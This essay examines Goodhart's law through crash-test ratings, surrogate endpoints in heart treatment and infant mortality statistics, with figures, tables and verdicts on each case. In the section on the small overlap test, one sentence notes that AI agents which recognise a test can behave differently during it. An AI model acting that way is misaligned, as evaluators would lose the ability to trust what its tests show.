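In the institute's original frontal test, 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier on the driver's side. By 2012 nearly every model earned the top rating, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The impact often misses the frame rails, the long beams that normally take much of the force, so the compartment around the driver takes that force.

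The institute introduced a test for this in 2012. A car travels at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that covers only 25 percent of its width, again on the driver's side, with a dummy the size of an average man at the wheel. Engineers then rate six things, and anything less than good adds penalty points. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012) sets the weights:

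| What engineers rate | Points if poor | Points if marginal | Points if acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck; chest (each) | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Structure; restraints and dummy movement; thigh and hip (each) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Lower leg and foot | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A total of 0 to 3 points makes the overall rating good, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. For example, IIHS (2015) gave one version of Ford's F-150 pickup a poor rating for structure and acceptable ratings for restraints, thighs and lower legs. Those ratings add up to 10 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 15 points, so the truck's overall rating was marginal.

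The structure rating depends mostly on how far parts such as the dashboard, pedals and door frame moved towards the driver. The institute scores this separately because the dummy has one size and one seating position, so low forces on it do not prove that a shorter driver sitting closer to the wheel would be safe. A carmaker that tuned the airbags to suit the dummy but let the compartment collapse would still get 10 demerit points.

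Insurance Journal (2012) reported that only three of the first 11 models tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury cars, earned good or acceptable ratings. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among the four that rated poor.

### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models to do better in the test, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. But the barrier had always hit the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how engineers ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating.

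| Model | Passenger-side rating | What differed from the driver side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion, possibly by chance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure almost identical, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion, possibly by chance |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
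| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

The RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on each side once engineers had removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the institute thought their makers had probably used a different material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side only. Some difference is normal because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell, but that could hardly account for a difference of 13 inches. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) names intrusion as the main reason for the worse passenger-side ratings.

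The Toyota RAV4 was rated poor on the driver's side in 2013, according to The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016). Toyota raised that rating to good by 2015 but did not make the same improvements to the passenger side. The company said it had taken "immediate steps" for the driver rather than wait until it could re-engineer both sides.

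The institute's account supports Toyota on this point. IIHS had begun with the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said that IIHS had even encouraged makers to start there if that meant they could improve more models quickly, though he expected them to protect both sides eventually. Becky Mueller, who led the study, told The New York Times that "the short term doesn't last forever" and that four years had passed.

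The engineers also ran the older, 40 percent test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned good ratings. Mueller was not surprised, because makers sell many of these models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the American passenger side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had previously tested only the driver's side. The older test is also easier to pass, which may explain part of the difference, but the RAV4's passenger side was much weaker than its driver's side only in the test that nobody had run on both sides. This is good evidence that the makers were responding to the test.

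The same response appears in two versions of the Ford F-150. The institute usually tests a model's best-selling version, which for the F-150 was the crew cab, with four full doors. Ford had strengthened the front of the crew cab's frame, and it earned a good rating. After people asked about the smaller extended cab, the institute tested it and found that Ford had left out the extra parts. The extended cab's pedals and footwell moved 10 to 13 inches towards the dummy. Zuby said that the omission "shortchanges buyers" who expected the same protection. In a statement that Autoblog (2015) published, Ford replied that it had started with the version that made up 83 percent of the F-150's retail sales. It added that the two trucks offered similar protection, which is hard to reconcile with the extended cab's poor structure rating.

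Ford fixed the extended cab for the 2016 model year by adding "wheel blockers" (IIHS, *2018 Ford F-150*), and the truck then earned a good rating. IIHS also began testing two cab styles of each large pickup (IIHS, *Tough Test for Pickups*).

### Was it a cobra effect?

Strengthening only the left front corner of a car to earn better ratings and awards has the form of a cobra effect, in which a reward encourages a shortcut that the regulator overlooked. Before 2012, makers had little reason to build one front corner much stronger than the other, so a crash test on the left was a fair guide to both. Once they had a reason to strengthen only the left, the test was no longer a reliable guide to the right.

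But Toyota's changes gave RAV4 drivers a stronger compartment, whereas breeding cobras did nothing to reduce the number of wild ones. The institute also knew about the shortcut, because it had recommended it. There is no sign that passengers lost protection. The 2015 RAV4 rated poor on the passenger side, as the 2013 model had on the driver's side, which suggests that Toyota had not changed the passenger side.

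The verdict therefore depends on whose safety is the goal. Reinforcing only the driver's side was a partial success for drivers, whom the institute had deliberately put first, but a causal failure for front passengers, because makers had raised the rating in a way that did not help them. The rating also misled buyers, who Mueller said expect a good rating to apply to both sides, so the verdict is "damaging" for the period before the institute started testing the passenger side. The extended-cab F-150 is closer to a cobra effect, because nobody had encouraged Ford to leave out the reinforcement. That failure was also "damaging" for a year and then "contained".

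Better scores brought real protection because carmakers had few other ways to raise them. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, identified three strategies in the redesigned cars: a stronger occupant compartment, fender structures that absorb energy, and added parts that push the car sideways off the barrier. Among the cars they examined, half of those with the least intrusion used elements of all three, and the changes added only modest weight. The third strategy seems the most likely to work better in the test than on the road, since a car that glances off a tree keeps moving and may hit something else. A stronger compartment helps wherever the crash happens. Steel also behaves the same way in a laboratory as on a road, whereas AI agents that can recognise a test can behave differently during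 it.

### Did fewer drivers die?

In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared the ratings with driver deaths on American roads from 2012 to 2020. They divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number of drivers involved in police-reported frontal crashes. Counting only drivers who had crashed separates how well a car protects its driver from how often its owners crash. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

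Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The figure was 11 percent for cars rated acceptable and 5 percent for cars rated marginal, though the 5 percent was not statistically significant. Moving a car out of the bottom two categories seems to have reduced its driver's risk of death much more than moving it from acceptable to good.

The 12 percent figure probably understates how much a good rating reduces deaths in small overlap crashes, the type the test was meant for. Federal databases do not identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and a good rating helped only in those crashes, a 12 percent reduction overall would require a reduction of 0.12 / 0.25 = 48 percent among them. The real figure is probably lower, because a stronger compartment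 should help in other frontal crashes too.

Other biases could make the effect look too large. The adjustments did not cover seat belt use or the age of the car. Cars with good ratings tend to be newer, so some of the benefit may come from other improvements that carmakers introduced at the same time. The researchers also worked for the institute whose ratings they evaluated, although the data on deaths came from public records.

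Seat belts do make a difference here, as Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, found when they estimated the effect of five of the institute's tests. People in the worse-rated cars wore belts less often. Separating belted from unbelted deaths, and leaving out those where belt use was unknown, reduced the total estimate from 52,937 lives saved to 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. For each year and test they calculated

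lives saved = D × E × (P − P₀) / (1 − E × P)

where D is the number of deaths, E is how much lower the death rate is in cars with a good rating than in all others, P is the share of rated cars with a good rating, and P₀ is that share when the test began. With 1,000 deaths, an E of 20 percent and a share that rose from 10 to 90 percent, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.82, or about 195 lives.

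The formula assumes that the tests caused the whole difference between good cars and the rest, and that the share of good cars would not have risen without them. Both assumptions favor the tests. Schumacher and colleagues note that a 2024 report for NHTSA did not attribute a specific number of saved lives to the institute's tests, because its count already included other vehicle improvements from the same period.

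They estimate that the driver-side small overlap test has saved 3,592 lives, or roughly 300 a year. Around 40,000 people a year die on US roads, so a real improvement of that size could be too small to see in the national death rate.

Even with these doubts, the evidence suggests that extremal failure was "not triggered" for drivers on average. The lower risk of death appeared across frontal crashes of every speed and angle, although makers designed for one speed, one barrier and one overlap and could have built cars that were stronger only in that crash.

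### When nearly every car is good

When IIHS began the small overlap test, it rated about 10 percent of the tested cars good and 40 percent poor. By 2023 virtually every car rated good on both sides. A rating that is the same for every car cannot help a buyer choose between them or predict which drivers will die.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart through a shared cause, because a strong compartment improves both the score and the driver's chance of surviving a crash. Once every maker builds one, scores and survival both improve, but the scores vary too little to be informative. The statistical relationship between them has collapsed, as Goodhart said it would, even though the makers did what the institute wanted. The remaining danger is that makers have no reason to improve further and buyers assume there is nothing left to fix.

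The institute's remedy is to change the test. It added the passenger-side version in 2017, and IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported much better results than in the study of small SUVs. No car had a marginal or poor structure, and the main problem was now airbags that failed to protect the passenger's head. The institute had announced a year earlier that it might add the test, and Mueller said that some makers had clearly been paying attention. (Choosing the side at random for each model would have been cheaper, but makers would then have had to fix both sides at once, and the institute had wanted quick improvements for drivers.)

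The measured effect of the passenger-side rating on deaths is small, at 3 percent for people wearing seat belts and 16 percent for people without them. But Schumacher and colleagues counted all front-seat deaths, and most of those killed were probably drivers, whom a stronger passenger side would help less.

The new programme also allowed regressional error. Makers whose cars already had good driver-side ratings could submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests, and IIHS would base a rating on those. A maker could in principle crash several cars and submit only the luckiest result. IIHS said it would run occasional audit tests, but without published audit results this risk remains "untested".

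In 2022 the institute updated its original frontal test by placing a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver. All 15 small SUVs in the first results, reported in IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022), had earned good ratings in the old version of the test, but only two did in the new one, and nine rated poor. The Tucson, the only car with a good rating on both sides in 2016, was among the nine.

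Carmakers had put airbags and advanced seat belts in the front, where the dummies sat, but often not in the back. In cars from the 2007 model year onward, belted people in the rear seats were 46 percent more likely to suffer a fatal injury than those in front. IIHS (2024) explained that this was because the front had become safer, not because the back had become more dangerous. As with the RAV4's passenger side, people in the untested seat missed an improvement but lost no protection.

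In the updated test, a shoulder belt that sat high on the dummy's chest gave a car what the institute called an "artificial benefit" in its score. The institute knew its first scoring method was crude and penalised very high belts as a stopgap. In 2024 it switched to a formula that corrects the chest reading for the belt's distance from the sensor. Five models moved up and eight moved down, so the verdict on this causal error is "contained".

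Since 2026 the institute has required a good result in the updated test for either of its awards. IIHS (2026) announced 63 winners in March, compared with 48 by the same point a year earlier under easier rules. The winners included the Tucson and the Honda HR-V, which had both rated poor when the rear dummy was introduced, but no minivans. Some fixes were small, such as the change Hyundai made to the Palisade's rear belt buckles before it qualified (IIHS, 2026). Nobody can yet tell whether these changes save lives, because Schumacher and colleagues had too few years of data to judge the updated test.

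The institute has kept up with carmakers partly because they change their cars slowly. Toyota needed about two years to raise the RAV4's rating on one side from poor to good, and the institute began testing the other side within five years of the first test. But it took 27 years to add a back-seat dummy to its frontal test. The 2026 Cadillac CT5, a design from 2019, rated poor in the updated front and side tests, and AutoGuide's *Cadillac Crashes Out Of IIHS Testing, Mazda and Subaru Get Gold Stars* reports that General Motors defended it by pointing to its five stars in the federal government's tests.

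## Heart treatments judged by test readings and by deaths

A stronger passenger compartment improves a car's crash-test score and also protects its driver on the road. But a medical treatment can improve the reading doctors monitor and still cause more patients to die.

Doctors call such a reading a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, often death. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for deaths from heart disease. Deaths may be rare or years away, so a trial that waits for them needs more patients and more time. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, adds that some trials are feasible only with a surrogate. Survival is the goal, the surrogate is the proxy, and the doctors who use it to choose treatments are the regulator.

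### Irregular beats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, often without feeling them. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* describes a group of survivors in which 26 percent had at least ten such beats an hour. These patients were 2.6 times as likely as the others to die within a year. The link held after the researchers allowed for other risk factors, such as a weakly pumping heart. Drugs could control about 90 percent of these irregular rhythms, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives.

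The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. According to Veeva's trial register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack and had at least six early beats per hour, with mild symptoms or none. They first took one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) openly, so that doctors could see whether it suppressed the early beats. Only patients for whom the drug had worked, judged by their early-beat counts, went on to the main comparison. They were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

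In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The institute stopped both drugs. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final totals after an average of ten months as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

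| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety testing, the results were similar.

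The harm showed up only in deaths, while fainting, heart failure and dangerous but survivable rhythms were about equally common in both groups. The manufacturers' earlier records on more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of the problem, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). This is probably because a heart attack survivor's sudden death looks like a result of the disease, and only a placebo group shows how many such deaths to expect without the drugs.

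### Why the reading predicted death but did not control it

A reading can predict death without causing it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 survivors have badly scarred hearts and a 20 percent risk of dying within a year, while the other 800 have a 5 percent risk. Frequent early beats occur in 150 of the badly scarred hearts and in 100 of the others. Of the 250 patients with frequent early beats, 35 die (30 + 5), or 14 percent. Of the other 750, 45 die (10 + 35), or 6 percent. Patients with frequent early beats have more than twice the risk, but in this example the beats cause none of the deaths, so a drug that eliminated them would prevent none of the 80 deaths. The earlier studies had tried to rule this out by adjusting for other risk factors, but they could adjust only for factors that had been measured.

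Heart damage probably caused both the early beats and many of the deaths, and the drugs reduced the beats but not the damage. The drugs probably also caused deaths in a separate way. The safety review mentions a proposal that they slowed the electrical signal through the heart, which makes it easier for the signal to circle back and start a dangerous rhythm, but nobody has established the mechanism for certain.

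Metric manipulation is the closest fit of the three causal subtypes, because the drugs directly changed the number of beats. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, manipulating the metric affects nothing else, so the death rate would have stayed at the placebo level. Instead it more than doubled, because the drugs themselves did additional harm.

The early beats may still have been harmful, and suppressing them may have saved a few patients while the drugs killed more. But Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing early beats. A doctor who judged by the beats alone could therefore have chosen a drug that killed patients over a beta blocker.

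The verdict is "damaging". The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the results came out, though many of them had other heart conditions and nobody knows how many died from taking the drugs. The failure did not need an adversary, because the drugs really did suppress the beats. Commercial interests did help the drugs spread, as Maloney says advertisements in medical journals had minimised the risk of dangerous rhythms.

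After the trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturers urged doctors to stop using the two drugs except for immediately life-threatening rhythms, which is why the later verdict is "contained". The correction may have gone too far. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions.

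### Faster treatment and a flat death rate

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart. Doctors can reopen the artery by threading a thin tube into it and inflating a balloon. The time from the patient's arrival to the balloon's inflation is called the door-to-balloon time, and American guidelines set a target of 90 minutes. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, made door-to-balloon time a core measure of hospital quality.

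Hospitals cut door-to-balloon times considerably, but Daniel Menees and colleagues reported in 2013 that this had not visibly reduced deaths. CardioExchange's *Too Much Emphasis on Door-to-Balloon Time?* (2013) summarises their study of almost 100,000 admissions. Between 2005–2006 and 2008–2009, the median time fell from 83 to 67 minutes, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 60 to 83 percent. Hospital mortality went from 4.8 to 4.7 percent. After risk adjustment, it fell from 5.0 to 4.7 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

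Menees and colleagues suggested that hospitals had been working on too small a part of the problem. Heart muscle starts to die when the artery closes, before the patient reaches the hospital, so once hospitals treat patients quickly, most of the remaining delay comes before arrival. If they are right, improving the proxy still helps, but each further improvement helps less.

Brahmajee Nallamothu and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* in November 2014, using the same registry. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows Risk of Mortality Increasing For Primary PCI* (2014) reports that the median time at 423 hospitals fell from 86 minutes in 2005 to 63 in 2011, while risk-adjusted hospital mortality rose from 4.7 to 5.3 percent. Yet for individual patients, shorter times were consistently associated with better survival, and each 10 minutes saved with 8 percent lower odds of dying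 in hospital.

They attributed this to a change in the patients. The number treated at these hospitals grew by 55 percent. In Ryan's (2014) interview, *Resolving the Questions About Door-to-Balloon Times*, Nallamothu added that quicker care was bringing in patients who would previously have died before treatment. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients die before treatment and 5 of the remaining 90 die after it. The death rate among those treated is 5.6 percent. If faster care gets 96 of the 100 to treatment alive and 8 of them die, that rate rises to 8.3 percent, even though total deaths fall from 15 to 12.

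So the treatment time may have been a sound proxy, and the death rate among treated patients was misleading because that group kept changing.

If the 8 percent figure measures a real effect, saving 23 minutes should have cut hospital mortality from 4.7 to about 3.9 percent. Instead, it was 5.3 percent. Sicker patients would have to account for the difference of 1.4 percentage points, even after the researchers had adjusted for the illnesses they could see. This is possible, but it is a lot to attribute to things nobody measured. Nallamothu himself said that the study had resolved the contradiction "at least partially".

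The 8 percent figure may also be too high. Nobody assigned patients at random to wait, and patients whose hearts stop on arrival tend both to wait longer and to die more often. In a Singapore registry, delays of up to 180 minutes were not associated with worse outcomes among patients who were not in shock (when the heart can no longer pump enough blood) (Ng, 2024, *Door-to-balloon time can be more lenient in STEMI*).

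Evidence from another national registry favours Nallamothu's explanation over Menees's. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, attributes the flat death rate mainly to delay before the hospital. But *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities* measured the total delay from first symptoms to treatment in 70,093 patients between 2006 and 2013. That delay also fell from 268 to 230 minutes, while deaths within a year rose from 7.1 to 10.8 percent and the patients' risk profile worsened. Delay before the hospital cannot explain a rise in deaths if the total delay was shrinking.

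The verdict on causal failure for treatment times is "not triggered", with moderate confidence, because opening the artery sooner restores blood to the heart sooner, which is how the treatment works. There was no comparably strong reason to think that suppressing early heartbeats would prevent deaths.

Hospitals can also improve their times by leaving out slow cases. The rules let them exclude a patient whose treatment was delayed for a reason outside the hospital's control, such as a cardiac arrest. Lee, Jollis and colleagues found in *Characteristic and Outcomes of Patients with ST-segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* that American hospitals reported such a delay for 24 percent of 74,372 patients between 2019 and 2021. Of the patients with a reported delay, 15.4 percent died in hospital, compared with 2.7 percent of the rest. Patients in shock, who are common in the excluded group,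 often gain the most from quick treatment.

Many exclusions are surely honest, but the rates varied between hospitals from 0 to 100 percent. An earlier comparison is more suspicious, because hospitals excluded 28 percent of patients from the times they reported to Medicare but only 12 percent in a separate registry. Lee and colleagues consider gaming a possible cause, since the figures affect hospitals' pay and public reputation. They also found that the hospitals that met the targets more often also excluded more patients, but were faster even when the excluded patients were counted. If there was gaming, it was adversarial failure by selection, and it seems to have made the figures look better without reversing the order of good and bad hospitals. The nearest verdict is a mild "damaging", because the exclusions continue and the published times leave out the patients most likely to die.

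### Prentice's criterion

Prentice, a statistician, published a test for surrogates in the same year that the arrhythmia trial stopped its two drugs. He required that a trial which looks for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice this comes down mainly to one equation:

death rate at time t, given S and x = death rate at time t, given S

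Here S is the patient's history on the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. Once S is known, knowing x must not improve the forecast of death. The surrogate must also predict death, since otherwise a change in it would not be evidence of a change in the risk of death.

For the arrhythmia trial, the criterion requires that two patients with the same history of early beats have the same risk of dying, whether they took flecainide or a placebo. If that had been true, patients whose beats the drug suppressed would have died no more often than patients on placebo, but they died more than twice as often.

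The criterion is hard to meet because most drugs have several effects, and it fails if even one of them changes the risk of death without acting through the surrogate. It also has to hold for the particular treatments being compared, so a surrogate that has worked for years can fail with a new drug. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

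His example of breast cancer screening shows another difficulty. To count advanced cancers instead of deaths, researchers must define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers left out kill almost nobody. But the definition must also be strict enough that a woman with advanced cancer has the same risk of death whether or not she attended screening. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but tends to make the second harder to meet.

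Checking the equation also requires data on deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, a 2025 review, found that only 14 of 57 screening trials consistently reported late-stage cancers at the point where a surrogate would be most useful. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about his concept. He cited a large prevention trial that had improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. A 2024 guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

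Most current surrogates have much weaker support. Cancer trials often measure how long patients live before their tumours grow, and researchers check whether drugs with a larger effect on that measure also have a larger effect on survival. The German institute that assesses treatments counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the correlation between the two effects is almost certainly at least 0.85. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a 2025 review of 18 British cancer drug appraisals, found that the appraisals reported the strength of this association for only 6 of 37 surrogates, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.95. At a correlation of 0.40, the effect on the surrogate accounts for 16 percent of the variation in the effect on survival.

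Surrogates also have a poor record after approval. A 2026 paper on prostate cancer drugs, *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, concludes that surrogates generally predict survival and quality of life badly. It cites a review in which only 14 percent of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates later showed longer survival. Some of the other 86 percent may have involved effective drugs, since follow-up studies can miss a real benefit, but patients had taken those drugs without knowing whether they would live longer.

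### Counting deaths from every cause

All-cause mortality resists causal failure because it measures part of the goal itself. A treatment can reduce deaths in a fixed group of patients over a fixed period only by keeping more of them alive through that period. The arrhythmia trial could show that encainide and flecainide killed patients without anyone needing to know how, or even suspect that they did, because it counted deaths from every cause.

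Counting only deaths from a particular cause can make a treatment look successful when it does not make patients more likely to survive. Amiodarone, another rhythm drug, cut deaths from irregular rhythms by 35 percent in a European trial of heart attack survivors but had no effect on deaths overall.

The group of patients also has to stay fixed. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups before treatment starts, so nobody can improve the result by changing who is counted. The registries of heart attack patients lacked this protection, and their death rates became hard to interpret even though the definition of death had not changed.

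Small effects are also hard to detect by counting deaths. If the arrhythmia drugs had lowered the death rate from 3.5 to 3.0 percent, the trial would have recorded about four fewer deaths in the treated group, too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers use surrogates partly for this reason, so giving them up means larger trials, longer waits or more uncertainty.

Survival is only part of what patients want from treatment. *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement*, a 2026 review of how European authorities assess new therapies, defines a clinical endpoint as a measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives". A death count measures only survival. It doesn't distinguish a patient who returns to work from one who survives with a severe disability, or show the benefit of a drug that relieves breathlessness without prolonging life. If the goal is a longer and better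 life, all-cause mortality is still a proxy, because a treatment that prolongs life but causes severe pain or disability can lower mortality while leaving patients worse off.

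## Infant mortality and the line between stillbirth and infant death

Infant mortality is the number of babies who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born alive. It includes deaths from every cause, as the arrhythmia trial did, but nobody fixes in advance which babies belong in the count. When a baby dies at or near birth, someone has to decide whether it was born alive, because the rate excludes stillbirths.

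The goal is for babies to survive and grow up healthy. The proxy has long been under pressure, partly because UNICEF and the OECD rank countries every year by infant mortality and related figures, as *Differences in perinatal and infant mortality in high-income countries* points out.

### From 142 deaths per 1,000 births to four

Few measures of welfare have moved as far as infant mortality, which makes it a good test of extremal Goodhart. In England, 142 of every 1,000 babies born in the 1880s died within a year, according to UK Parliament's *Survival of the littlest*. By 2010 the rate in England and Wales was four per 1,000, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts it at 3.9 for 2024. The number of infant deaths fell from 140,495 in 1901, according to Vision of Britain's *England and Wales Country (Dep) : Infant Deaths*, to 2,318 in 2024.

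Relabelling infant deaths as stillbirths could not have produced the fall in infant mortality since the 1880s. England and Wales had 3.9 stillbirths per 1,000 births in 2024. If every one had really been an infant death, infant mortality would have been about 8 per 1,000, still more than 90 percent below the 1880s rate.

The rate may be a weaker guide to child health now that it is so low. When one baby in seven died, a falling rate probably meant less infection and better food, which helped the surviving children too. At 3.9 per 1,000, most childhood illness does not affect the rate, and the remaining deaths are concentrated among babies born extremely early. In 2023, babies born before 24 weeks of pregnancy made up 0.1 percent of live births but 37.4 percent of deaths in the first 28 days, according to the ONS. Between 2010 and 2022, the death rate in those 28 days fell by 37.5 percent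 for babies born at 37 to 41 weeks, but by only 6.6 percent for those born before 24 weeks.

The figures for these very early births depend heavily on how staff record them. MBRRACE-UK, the programme that monitors baby deaths across the UK, explains that the official statistics include stillbirths only from 24 weeks, but include deaths of babies born alive at any gestation. A baby born at 23 weeks is therefore left out if born dead, but adds one live birth and one infant death if it lives for a few minutes.

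Suppose that, in every 1,000 births, staff start to record one more baby born before 24 weeks as a live birth. About 78 percent of such babies die within 28 days, so infant mortality would rise by roughly 0.8 per 1,000. An increase of that size would have been about 0.5 percent of the rate in the 1880s, but it would be 20 percent of the rate today.

In England and Wales, deaths in the first 28 days rose from 2.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 live births between 2014 and 2019. Infant Journal reports that the ONS found that an increase in the share of live births occurring before 24 weeks contributed to the rise. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate could have concluded that hospitals were getting worse at caring for newborns.

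This is an extremal failure by change of regime, because the deaths that dominate the rate now differ in kind from those that dominated it in the 1880s. The verdict for England and Wales is "contained". ONS publishes death rates by length of pregnancy, and its rate for England excluding births before 24 weeks was lower in 2024 than in 2010. The overall rate also still varies with social conditions. The Health Foundation finds growing gaps between ethnic groups, and notes that premature birth and poor growth in the womb, two of the main causes of infant death, are more common among deprived families.

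Comparisons between countries are less reliable. *Epidemiological difference could explain the higher infant mortality in Chile* (Donoso and Carvajal, 2020) cites figures for babies who weigh less than 500 grams at birth. Belgium recorded 1 such live birth per 10,000, and the United States recorded 16.9. These babies accounted for 1 percent of newborn deaths in Luxembourg and 31.1 percent in the United States. Health could hardly differ that much between rich countries, so much of the gap must come from what each country registers. *Differences in perinatal and infant mortality in high-income countries* notes that governments use infant mortality rankings to judge their health systems. The verdict on extremal Goodhart is therefore "damaging" for rankings of countries that already have low rates.

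### Six late fetal deaths for every early death in Cuba

Cuba's official infant mortality rate fell from 38.7 in 1970 to 7.9 in 1996 and 4.0 in 2017 and 2018, according to *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba?* (González, 2023). *Mortality decline in Cuba, 1900–1959* describes how the country's leaders treated the rate as evidence that their social policies worked. Doctors faced penalties for missing health targets, according to a passage from *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* (Berdine, Geloso and Powell, 2018) quoted by Econlib.

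The evidence of misreporting comes from comparing deaths before birth with deaths soon after it. A *late fetal death* is the death before birth of a fetus weighing at least 500 grams, roughly the weight at 22 weeks. An *early neonatal death* is the death of a live-born baby in its first seven days. Of the two, only early neonatal deaths count towards infant mortality.

Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017), in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country’s Health*, compared Cuba's figures for 2004 with those of European countries that recorded late fetal and early neonatal deaths consistently. In those countries, the ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths ranged from 1.04 in Denmark to 3.03 in Spain. Cuba reported 1,675 late fetal deaths and 271 early neonatal deaths, a ratio of about 6.

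Late fetal and early neonatal deaths share many causes, so countries with better care in pregnancy should have lower rates of both. Cuba's early neonatal rate was lower than Germany's, but its late fetal rate was about twice that of the worst European country. If staff record a baby who died an hour after birth as stillborn, the late fetal count goes up and the early neonatal count goes down, which matches the pattern in the Cuban figures. Demographers had used the same reasoning to look for misreporting in the Soviet republics.

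To correct the rate, Gonzalez and Gilleskie assume that Cuba reported the total number of deaths around birth accurately and only divided them wrongly. This is plausible, because 99.9 percent of Cuban births took place in health facilities, and a death around birth belongs in the total whether or not the baby ever breathed. If the true ratio is r, then

early neonatal deaths = (late fetal + early neonatal deaths reported) / (1 + r)

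Spain's ratio of 3.03 would give 1,946 / 4.03 = 483 early neonatal deaths instead of 271. Adding the 465 babies who died later in their first year would make 948 infant deaths among 127,192 live births, or 7.45 per 1,000.

Nobody knows Cuba's true ratio, but it has been estimated in two ways. One method uses the European range, an idea Gonzalez introduced in *Infant Mortality in Cuba: Myth and Reality* (2015). The other predicts the ratio from conditions in Cuba, such as the abortion rate, the share of babies with low birth weight and the number of teenage mothers.

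| Assumed ratio | Late fetal deaths | Early neonatal deaths | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported, about 6 | 1,675 | 271 | 5.79 |
| 3.03, highest in Europe | 1,463 | 483 | 7.45 |
| 1.84, typical in Europe | 1,261 | 685 | 9.04 |
| 1.37, predicted for Cuba | 1,125 | 820 | 10.11 |
| 1.04, lowest in Europe | 990 | 955 | 11.16 |

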